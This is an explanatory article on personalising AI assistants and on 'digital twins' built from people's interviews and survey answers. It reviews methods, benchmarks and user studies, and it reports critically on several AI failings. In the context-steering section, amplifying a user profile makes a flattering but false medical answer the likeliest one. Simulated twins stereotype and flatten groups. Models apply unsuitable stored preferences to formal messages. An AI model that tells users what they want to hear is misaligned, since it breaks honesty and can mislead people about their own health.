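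Adapters could have a privacy advantage if they are trained on the user's phone, because the user's history could then stay there. Liu and colleagues mention PocketLLM, a method for training models on phones with little memory. This works only for models small enough to run on a phone. If a large model runs on a company's servers, the company would still have to receive the adapter and the question.

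### Changing the answer while the model writes it

An assistant can also leave both the weights and the profile as they are and change how strongly the profile affects each word. Liu and colleagues describe a method of this kind called CoS, short for context steering. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the profile in the prompt and once without it. The difference shows what the profile contributed, and the software exaggerates it:

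P′(word) ∝ P(word | profile) × (P(word | profile) / P(word | no profile))^λ

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The profile has no effect at λ = −1 and its normal effect at λ = 0, and higher values strengthen the effect.

Suppose the assistant is explaining Jean's scan and its next phrase is either "a little low" or "mildly reduced". The probabilities are invented.

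| | "A little low" | "Mildly reduced" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the profile | 20% | 80% |
| With the profile (λ = 0) | 60% | 40% |
| λ = 1 | 90% | 10% |
| λ = 2 | 98% | 2% |

A user could control λ with a slider that ranges from generic answers to highly personal ones. Each answer takes about twice the computation, because the model runs once with the profile and once without it.

The formula amplifies changes in content as well as style. If Jean's profile also mentions that she worries a lot, this might raise the probability of "fine" instead of "low" from 2% to 10%. The probability of "fine", which is false, then becomes 38% at λ = 1 and 77% at λ = 2. A small tendency to tell users what they would like to hear can therefore make a false answer the most likely one.

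*Personalize Your LLM* (2025) introduces Chameleon, a method that uses a person's history to generate pairs of answers, one that fits the user and one that doesn't. It then looks for the directions that separate the two kinds in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while answering, and edits the activations along those directions whenever the model answers. This requires far less data than training an adapter.

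Chameleon also worked better when it pooled all users' pairs and applied the same edit to everyone. The researchers present this as an advantage because pooling is faster and helps users with no history. But the result also suggests that much of what the edit captured was common to the whole group. The same doubt applies to the finding that volunteers preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's.

A simpler option is to have the model write several answers and find out which one the user likes. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) presents UserAlign, a method that has the user compare answers until it can select one with enough confidence. On one of its tests, the win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 85% after about five and 96% after about 21. On another, it took about 34 questions to reach 86%. That many questions may be worth answering for a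 wedding speech, but probably not for a suggestion about what to cook.

### What each route costs

The routes differ less in how well they can express a preference than in what happens to the preference afterwards.

| Route | What it needs from the user | Cost per user | Inspecting and deleting | Moving to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | One statement can be enough | A few kilobytes and a slightly longer prompt | Easy, if the company shows all of it | Copy the text |
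| Retrieval of past texts | Past texts on a related subject | Storage, and a search for each answer | Readable text by text | Copy the texts, and perhaps retrain the search |
| Own adapter | A body of past texts or choices | About 41 megabytes and a training run | Unreadable, and easy to delete only as a whole | Train every user's adapter again |
| Generated adapter | A profile | One pass through the hypernetwork | Edit the profile and generate again | Train one new hypernetwork |
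| Amplified profile (CoS) | A profile | About twice the computation per answer | As for a text profile | Copy the text and choose λ again |

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. The product B × A corrects one table W, and a new model has different tables, often of a different size. Developers now replace their models every few months, so Jean's adapter would need frequent retraining even if her tastes never changed. Retraining requires the company to keep the history it trained the adapter on, so a user who wants her data gone must ask the company to delete both the history and the adapter.

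## How closely a model can reproduce one person's answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the Stanford study described earlier, reported that twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of different people on different questions and found them only slightly more accurate than a model given no information about the person.

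The two results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues revised their study in late 2026, using a newer model, stricter question selection and more baselines, which makes the results easier to compare.

| | Park and colleagues, revised | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,052 US adults | 1,784 US adults |
| What the twins knew | A long interview, survey answers, or both | Answers to more than 500 questions |
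| Main model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| What they had to predict | 150 questions from the General Social Survey, five personality traits, five games for money, five experiments | 164 outcomes from 19 new studies |
| Main measures | Share of answers exactly right, average error | Closeness of answers, correlation across people |

The General Social Survey is a long-running US survey on subjects such as religion, government spending and gun permits. The Stanford participants did the interview once and everything else twice, about two weeks apart. A participant's test-retest consistency is how closely their two sets of answers match.

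### What "85% as accurate" means

In the 2024 version, twins running on GPT-4o gave the participant's exact answer to 68.9% of the survey questions. Participants repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%.

The trouble with this ratio is that a method can score well on it without knowing anything about the person. Americans agree on many of these questions. In the revised data, always guessing the commonest answer is right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeat themselves 79.5% of the time, so this guess already has a relative accuracy of 75%. A more informative measure starts from there:

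share of the gap closed = (twin − commonest answer) / (test-retest − commonest answer)

For the best prompted twin this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%.

| Method | Exactly right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a self-written persona | 59.7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o with the interview | 65.6% | 31% |
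| Claude Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, with both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

GPT-4o's figure is lower than in 2024 because the revision drops the questions that overlapped with the interview. On the remaining questions, the kind of twin that produced the 85% headline figure closed less than a third of the gap. The current twins do much better, closing two thirds of it, which is a good result for a method that needs no training on the survey.

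Comparing the twins with the most common answer is a little unfair, because someone has to run the survey to find that answer, whereas a prompted twin can answer a question that nobody has asked yet. The baseline is still useful for showing how much of a score has nothing to do with the individual.

Test-retest consistency isn't an upper limit on a model's accuracy either. As with repeated preference comparisons, a model that always predicted someone's usual answers would be right more often than that person repeats them. A twin that matched the participants' 79.5% consistency could therefore still lack a lot of information about them.

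Part of the best twins' score also seems to reflect how people happened to answer on a particular day. The twins were given survey answers from the first round and predicted other answers from that round. When the predictions are scored against the second round instead, the twin with both sources drops from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twin stays at about 60%. Someone in a gloomy mood may answer several questions gloomily, which makes it easier for a twin given some of those answers to predict the others.

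A twin built from much less than the full interview is almost as accurate. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Twins built from bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking, scored 68.7%. This fits with interviews being most useful for questions about facts and behaviour. They state or imply the answers to 70% of those questions, but only 26% of questions about politics. Other survey answers are the better source for attitudes.

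### Personality, money and experiments

The personality test scores five broad traits, such as extraversion and openness, from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gives an average error of 0.65 points, and demographic twins do no better. The error is 0.57 for twins built from interviews, 0.49 for twins built from survey answers, and 0.47 for twins built from both. When participants retake the test, their own answers give an error of 0.30, so the best twins get about halfway from 0.65 to the participants' own consistency.

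In the games, however, the prompted twins were only about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. In one game, the participant has $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. In another, four people choose how much of their $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally. With all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average gives an error of 0.28, and the five kinds of prompted twin had errors of 0.27 to 0.29. The twins with the most information were no better than the rest. Participants had an error of 0.21 when they played again, which suggests that their choices were at least partly predictable.

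Interviews apparently contain very little evidence of how a person will play economic games. When Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts for such evidence, it found any basis for a prediction in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this affects their choices when money is at stake. This is a reason to doubt that a twin can predict purchases, although sharing $5 with a stranger differs from shopping.

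In the experiments, the researchers randomly gave participants different versions of a situation. For example, some read that a nursing-home employee had switched patients' medication on purpose, and others read that it was an accident. The researchers then recorded how many chose a task about blame or punishment. Researchers usually measure such an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

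Twins were good at ranking the five effects by size. The correlation with the participants' effects was 0.92 for twins with both sources, though a correlation based on five points is fragile. But the twins exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of 4.9 with both sources and 8.2 with demographics alone.

This would make twins unreliable for planning experiments, which is one of the uses researchers have in mind for them. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the standardised effect size. If the real effect is 0.2, that is 400 people per group. If a twin study inflated the effect 4.9 times, to 0.98, researchers would plan for only 17 people per group, and an experiment that small would fail to detect the real effect about nine times in ten.

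In one experiment, participants were about equally willing to harm a stranger for money whether he was called just "a man" or given a name and a character. Simulated twins with an interview also showed no clear effect. Demographic twins were more willing to harm the unnamed man, and twins with only survey answers were less willing. A researcher who relied on either of the last two kinds of twins would have reported an effect that the participants didn't show.

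### Nineteen studies on new questions

Toubia and colleagues reported encouraging results for digital twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins reproduced people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for people retaking the same tests and 59.2% for random guessing. But they didn't compare these twins with ones built only from demographics, and most of the tests were famous experiments that were probably described in the language model's training data.

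Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same panel back for new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. They preregistered all 164 outcomes. Their measure of accuracy gives credit for being close:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If Jean Pollard answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

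| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved on the accuracy that 14 demographic questions gave. They did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's output improved the results slightly (accuracy 0.752, correlation 0.23). GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did no better overall.

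The twins' averages were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome. Firms buy twins to avoid asking people, but Peng and colleagues point out that the average of about ten real people would be roughly as accurate.

Much of the problem may be in the data. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model (XGBoost, which combines many decision trees) on real answers to each new question, using the same personal information. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people's answers. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, yet they matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people. They were evidently extracting a good part of the useful information in the 500 answers. Either those answers are weak predictors of how someone will react to a particular job advert or news story, or the reactions themselves are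 partly random.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers calculate correlation differently. Park and colleagues calculate it for each person across questions, which shows whether the twin's answers are higher on the questions where the person's are higher. Peng and colleagues calculate it for each question across people, to see whether people who score higher have twins who also score higher. In this invented example, four people and their twins rate three statements from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the person's answer first and the twin's second.

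| | "Honesty matters to me" | "I trust doctors" | "I would enjoy skydiving" | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean | 7, 7 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 0.99 |
| Omar | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.92 |
| Ruth | 7, 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| Dev | 6, 6 | 4, 5 | 1, 1 | 0.98 |
| Correlation across people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |

Every twin looks excellent when its answers are compared with its own person's across all the questions, with an average accuracy of 92% by the closeness formula. But the twins are useless for comparing different people's answers to the same question. The twins' answers reflect that people care about honesty and mostly don't want to skydive, but not who trusts doctors more than whom. Social scientists usually need those differences between people, for instance to find out which patients are likely to skip their medicine.

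The same thing happened with the real personality data. The demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 across each person's five traits, even though their errors were as large as those from predicting the average for everyone. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, and a model can predict this without information about the particular person. The 0.86 that Park and colleagues report for their best twins is therefore not comparable with the 0.20 from Peng and colleagues.

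Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the Twin-2K-500 tests with six models, most of them newer than the model used originally, and calculated both kinds of correlation on the same data. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random. Correlations within a person were medium to large.

The measures can't fully explain the contrast between the two studies, because their estimates of how much rich data adds to accuracy also differ. It added 12 percentage points over demographics alone on the General Social Survey, but only 0.2 points in the 19 new studies. The second figure understates the benefit because the scoring gives credit for near misses, so that even random answers score 63%. If people were as consistent on the new questions as they were on the original Twin-2K-500 tests,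 at about 82%, a model with no personal data would trail them by about 8 points. By this loose estimate, the full twins would have closed a sixth of that gap, which is still far from two thirds.

The type of question probably matters most. The General Social Survey asks about circumstances and lasting attitudes, which a life story or a related answer often reveals. For example, when a twin had to predict someone's view of premarital sex, its prompt could include that person's view of sex between teenagers. Most of the new studies had no such closely related information. A person's scores for anxiety and thrift are a poor guide to whether they will share a particular article. Rich data also added nothing in the Stanford games, where the results look much more like those of Peng and colleagues than like the rest of the Stanford study.

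Using a better model seems to improve accuracy less than adding the interview does. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of interview twins by 3.9 points and that of demographic twins by 4.2. The newer model was better at guessing what Americans think, but the benefit of having the interview stayed at about nine points.

### What twins distort

Many of a twin's errors aren't random, so they don't average out when someone studies a large group. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and how much interviews and survey answers together reduce them. The twins didn't fully match the people on any of the five shown below.

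| | Demographic twins | Twins with both sources | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to a question | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Pull towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | None |

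Twins give too many moderate answers and too few extreme ones. Peng and colleagues found less variation among twins than among people for 154 of their 164 outcomes. Consistent with this, Zhang and Ma found that twins overestimate people who score low and underestimate people who score high. This narrower spread also contributes to the inflated experimental effects, because Cohen's d divides by the spread.

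For a single person, though, some compression is correct. If nobody can tell whether Jean would answer 2 or 6, then 4 is the safest guess. The guesses with the smallest squared errors have a spread equal to the true spread multiplied by the correlation between guess and truth. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guesses vary half as much as people's real answers. This is the same conflict as with the 100 bus drivers. Twins that varied as much as real people would make a more realistic crowd, but Jean's twin would predict Jean's answers less accurately.

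The second and third rows show that twins are also too consistent. A real conservative often holds a few liberal views, but a twin of that person is more likely to give the conservative answer to every question. Simulated populations therefore look more divided along party lines than real ones.

### Stereotypes and flattened groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) argues that this lack of variety is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. A model misportrays a group if, for example, it answers as outsiders imagine the group's members would. It flattens the group if it gives the members nearly the same answers. If 100 simulated bus drivers all had "only some" confidence in doctors, the results would leave out the drivers who trust doctors completely and those who have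 good reason not to trust them at all. Some groups have long had others speak for them, and a simulation could continue this while appearing to consult them.

The objection applies most directly to prompts that contain little more than an identity, and the evidence on those prompts supports it. On the General Social Survey, demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75% of the time, but with the person they were supposed to represent only 61% of the time. When the prompt included both sources, the twins agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

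Peng and colleagues are more pessimistic about rich data. Their full twins differed from demographic twins by an average of 0.13 of the scale and from the real people by 0.25, which they interpret as stereotyping. This pattern doesn't by itself establish stereotyping, because even an unbiased forecaster who could predict people only weakly would keep most guesses near the average, and so closer to another forecaster's guesses than to real people's scattered answers. The full twins' small gain in accuracy over demographic twins is better evidence that the 500 answers had little influence.

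Twins are also more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the Stanford data, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points for demographic twins and 5.2 points for twins with both sources. The participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points, so the remaining gap may reflect differences in how stable people's answers are. Between racial groups, the gap was 1.8 points for demographic twins but 3.6 points for interview twins, which is about the same as the difference in the participants' own consistency.

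Political bias seems to depend on the model and the question. About 45% of the Twin-2K-500 participants supported more deportations, while 74% of their twins, which ran on a small version of GPT-4.1, opposed them. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. With Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right across 92 politically charged questions, though errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

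### Twins that know too much

Rich data has done least to fix models' tendency to be more rational and better informed than people. Toubia and colleagues asked participants about a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their simulated twins. To test whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses, they also asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. The prompt did not remove the model's knowledge of the answer, and 98.8% of the twins correctly gave 54.

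Newer models vary a lot on these tests. Of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, Gemma-4-31B reproduced five and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek reproduced more because it responds more like people or just because it learned more from the published research. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Digital twins showed it strongly in a classic published version of the experiment and not at all in a new one.

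Richer data does seem to help models reproduce the gaps in a person's knowledge. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the insurer AXA, tested digital twins of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. Some twins had seven demographic facts, and others had about 175 answers from a European survey on health, work and finances. Twins with only demographics gave too many correct answers to questions about money and too few "don't know" answers. The twins with survey answers were closer to the real people, though still too knowledgeable. That makes sense, because someone's other answers can show that they struggle with numbers.

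Knowing that Jean is bad at percentages doesn't reveal how much of her $5 she would give away, which may be why the same kind of data didn't improve results in the Stanford games. Fine-tuning on human answers reduced most of the other distortions more than prompting did, but it didn't help in the games either. There it made the selfish twins too generous and gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of people's behaviour, such as their everyday computer use, with their consent.

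### Whether a twin's score means the same thing

Even when a digital twin has the right personality score, the score may not mean the same thing as it does for a person. Psychologists measure openness, for example, with several questions about things like art, ideas and imagination. Among real people, answers to some of these questions are more closely tied to the trait than others. If these ties differ among twins, a twin's openness score of 4 can't be compared directly with a person's. The comparison requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the trait in the same way in both groups.

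Zhang and Ma tested this on two personality questionnaires, using four models and varying the information given to the twins. On the first, the twins' answers often grouped into the expected five traits, but no combination of model and input matched people in how strongly the questions were tied to those traits. More than half the questions differed significantly. On the second, the match was partial. More relevant information improved the predictions but didn't bring full measurement invariance. A selection of answers related to the five traits worked almost as well as all the available information.

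Simulated people can match the averages and still mislead a researcher about what explains them. Garzón and colleagues used simulated people to repeat an earlier US study of retirement saving. In the original, saving depended on how much people thought about the future, knew about finance and accepted risk, and these factors also changed one another's effects. Demographic twins reproduced the separate effects but missed the interactions. Survey-anchored twins recovered significant interactions, but some of their effects had the wrong size or direction. A pension fund that designed a campaign around those effects could target the wrong people.

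Twins are also weak at reflecting change over time. Zhang and Ma used data from a panel surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the twins the date and current news. The models usually recognised this information, but it changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point for three of the four models. That casts doubt on using twins to predict reactions to sudden shocks, which is one of the main reasons for building them. A twin made from a year-old interview mostly describes the person as they were then, and giving it news of later events may not be enough to update it.

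## How well assistants fit the people they serve

Researchers can score a digital twin by asking the person it simulates the same question and comparing the answers. An assistant's response has no correct answer to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether it suits the user. Most tests of tailoring use invented users and have a language model do the judging.

### Scoring answers against a user's own criteria

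*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell an answer that meets a particular user's needs from one that doesn't. It uses 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a question-answering successor to LaMP. Each question comes with a list of about five things the asker wanted the answer to cover. Ma, Gao and colleagues asked a language model to write two answers to each question, one that covered the list and one that avoided it. A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the first answer higher.

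The two answers should differ only in how well they fit the user, and they nearly do. Human annotators rated the first answer about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second about 1.5. They rated the general helpfulness of the two answers at about 4.9 and 4.4. Some gap in helpfulness was probably unavoidable, since an answer that avoids everything the user wanted is also less helpful.

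The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time on lifestyle questions, 75.51% on society and 72.36% on art. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but Gemini and most of the other models had no information about the users in this test. Since Gemini was still right about three times in four, much of what these users wanted must be what most people would want. In one example, a criterion was how to communicate with a supervisor, and the better answer advised talking to the supervisor, which would suit almost anyone with that problem.

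When Gemini received the list of criteria, it scored 98 to 99%. The difference of more than 20 points is roughly what a system could gain by working out the criteria from a user's earlier posts. So far, no method has achieved much of that gain. Putting the posts in the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the criteria from the posts, and giving those predictions to the reward model, mostly only recovered the lost accuracy. On lifestyle questions, the hidden-variable method reached 70.5% with the user's profile, while an ordinary reward model with a smaller base and no profile reached 71.2%. The benchmark is a harsh test of the hidden-variable method because each user asks only one question, and the method normally learns from several comparisons per user.

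Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better answers in use. They had six reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, then used the same reward models to train it. A judge model scored the resulting answers against the users' criteria. The reward model that did best on the benchmark came first both times, but the one that did worst came second both times. The rank correlations between benchmark scores and answer scores were 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 means the same order. Older benchmarks built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena reached no more than 0.14. With only six models, though, chance alone often produces correlations of this size, so it is still unproven that the benchmark predicts performance in use.

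### Following a preference over a long history

An assistant also has to recognise a preference when the user reveals it and apply it much later. Two benchmarks from 2025, PrefEval and PersonaMem, test this by placing a preference in a long conversation history and then asking something that depends on it. In both, the model picks from several replies. PrefEval also tests answers the model writes itself, but scores them only as right or wrong.

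In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test called RealPref. They had GPT-4.1 invent 100 users with ten preferences each and write conversations that reveal each preference in four different ways. In one of their examples, a user prefers guesthouses to chain hotels, and the test question is where to stay in Barcelona. This table illustrates the four ways with made-up remarks.

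| How the user reveals the preference | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I prefer guesthouses to chain hotels." |
| Mention within another conversation | "For the tennis trip I need new shoes, a racket bag and a guesthouse, since I prefer those to chains." |
| Implied by the wording | "Who flies to Spain to sleep in the same room they could get at home?" |
| Implied by experience | She books a chain hotel, complains later that nobody there knew the area, and months afterwards praises the owner of a guesthouse. |

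Unrelated conversations lengthen the history to between 2,000 and 247,000 tokens. A judge model scores free-form answers from 1 to 5 on whether they recognise the user's preference, follow it and give useful advice.

GPT-5's scores fell significantly at each step as the history grew from 2,000 to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens. They fell further at 142,000 tokens when most of the unrelated material came after the preference rather than around it. Its scores were also lower for implied preferences than for stated ones. Llama 3.3 70B's scores didn't fall significantly as preferences became less explicit. Guo and colleagues suspect that such models rarely use preferences in free answers, however users express them, so the steady scores aren't a strength.

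The main difficulty seems to be finding a user's preference in a long history, rather than understanding hints about it. Given only the relevant conversations, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly judged whether a suggestion suited the user 95% of the time, even when the user's experience only implied the preference. Given 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 mini was right about 82% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 68%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

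Better memory helps assistants recognise and follow users' preferences. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a 142,000-token history and compared ordinary retrieval with Mem0, a system that extracts and stores memories during conversations. Both scored about 4.5 out of 5 for recognising preferences that were stated directly, but Mem0 scored 4.3 and retrieval 3.7 when the preferences were implied by experience. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT also got better at following preferences as its memory system improved.

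Multiple-choice scores need more caution, because a model can often pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% of RealPref's four-option questions correctly without seeing the user's history, compared with 25% for guessing. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so the right one stands out.

RealPref also includes 300 preferences that users never reveal in conversation but that a model could infer from their other preferences. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want eco-friendly cleaning products too. Models did worse on these, but it isn't obvious that they should do better. A real person might care a great deal about what she puts on her skin and still buy the cheapest bleach, and because RealPref's users are invented, nobody can ask them whether the inference is right.

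### Knowing when to leave a preference alone

In RealPref, an answer gets full marks for recognising a preference only if it is "consistently centered on the preference". This criterion makes little sense when the preference has little to do with the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can judge when a preference is relevant. In its benchmark, RPEval, the model is given a request and a stored preference, and must decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate.

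Suppose a user asks where to eat over the holidays. The table's example preferences come from the benchmark's guidelines. The percentages show how often people and models chose the right use for a preference, across all test preferences of that type.

| Stored preference | Right use | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats fast food on weekdays | Ignore it | 86% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
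| Likes spicy food | Support: include some spicy options | 100% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Vegetarian | Dominate: suggest only places that suit a vegetarian | 98% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

GPT-5 misused 88% of the preferences it should have ignored, despite instructions to judge whether each one applied. When a request came with several preferences, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2 to 6% for the models.

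Feng and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%. The right answers are also partly a matter of opinion, since people disagreed with 14% of the "ignore" labels. GPT-4.1 invented the preferences to fit each label, and human annotators then checked the test set.

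Some cases are less debatable. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models write formal messages, such as a loan application, for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. One model signed off as "Rambo" in a message to an insurance agent. Other preferences, such as bold type, suited some of the messages. The table shows how often models applied each kind of preference, first with a standard memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use only those that suited the task.

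| | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

One instruction prevented most of Gemini's and Claude's errors with little downside, which suggests that these models could often tell what was suitable but hadn't been told that it mattered. The instruction doesn't eliminate the problem, as Yoon and colleagues emphasise.

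An instruction helps less when the right choice is subtler. Feng and colleagues collected failures from a commercial assistant and had a model answer the same requests again. The model used every stored preference correctly in 48% of cases with an ordinary prompt, but in only 13% when the prompt told it to judge whether the preferences applied. They raised the figure to 73% by having the model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to count. For example, if a user who eats burgers on weekdays asks a general question about holiday dining, the wording is evidence that the habit doesn't matter, because someone who wanted a burger would probably have asked for a burger place.

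### What real users choose

Few researchers have had real people compare tailored answers with ordinary ones, and the results are mixed. The most direct test of memory is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with the most relevant memories in the prompt and once without any. The participants chose between the two answers to their own questions.

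| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, users preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, and GPT-5.2's by 44% to 35%. For Gemini, they preferred the answers without memory by 60% to 31%. Whether memory helps therefore depends on how the model uses it. The researchers selected the 15 of each participant's 100 questions where memory changed the answer most, so the results exaggerate how often memory helps or hurts.

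The same study gives a good reason to distrust model judges. In comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model chose it 81% of the time. Neither predicted users' choices much better than always picking the answer without memory, which was right 55% of the time. A benchmark that relies on such judges could reward an assistant for mentioning a user's life in ways the user doesn't want.

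A judge can do better with training. The study's own reward model, trained on other participants' choices, was right 72.8% of the time. Its two strongest clues were that users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, neither of which has to do with memory. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) gives its judge notes on each user and adjusts the judge's scores to match human satisfaction ratings. This made the judge more accurate than generic ones, and the researchers then used it to compare assistants without collecting new human ratings. However, it may be less reliable for an assistant that personalises in ways absent from the original ratings.

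The largest experiment with real people is *PRISM-X*, in which 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the first on everyone's PRISM ratings. They trained the second on the same ratings but added a short learned code for each participant, equivalent to ten tokens, so that it could also adapt to the individual. The third received a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was the generic model. All four used Llama 3.1 8B, except for some versions of the third.

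| | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on pooled preferences. The individual code added about 1.5 points. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more for a weekly subscription to the individually tuned model than to the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

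Putting a description of the user in the prompt made the answers worse, mainly by making them shorter. Once Kirk and colleagues took length into account, the model given the description no longer ranked significantly below the generic one. They also note that more capable models probably use such descriptions better than the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models they tested. The finding is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT's memory, which also holds practical facts that a PRISM profile lacks.

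Smaller studies are more favourable. Volunteers who tested PReF usually preferred a personalised assistant's replies to ordinary ones, as did participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), who preferred them in 62% of comparisons. Participants in the 2026 study also generally liked replies that left them in control, for instance by asking before acting, so some of that 62% may reflect behaviour that would please everybody rather than personalisation.

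### An experiment that would settle it

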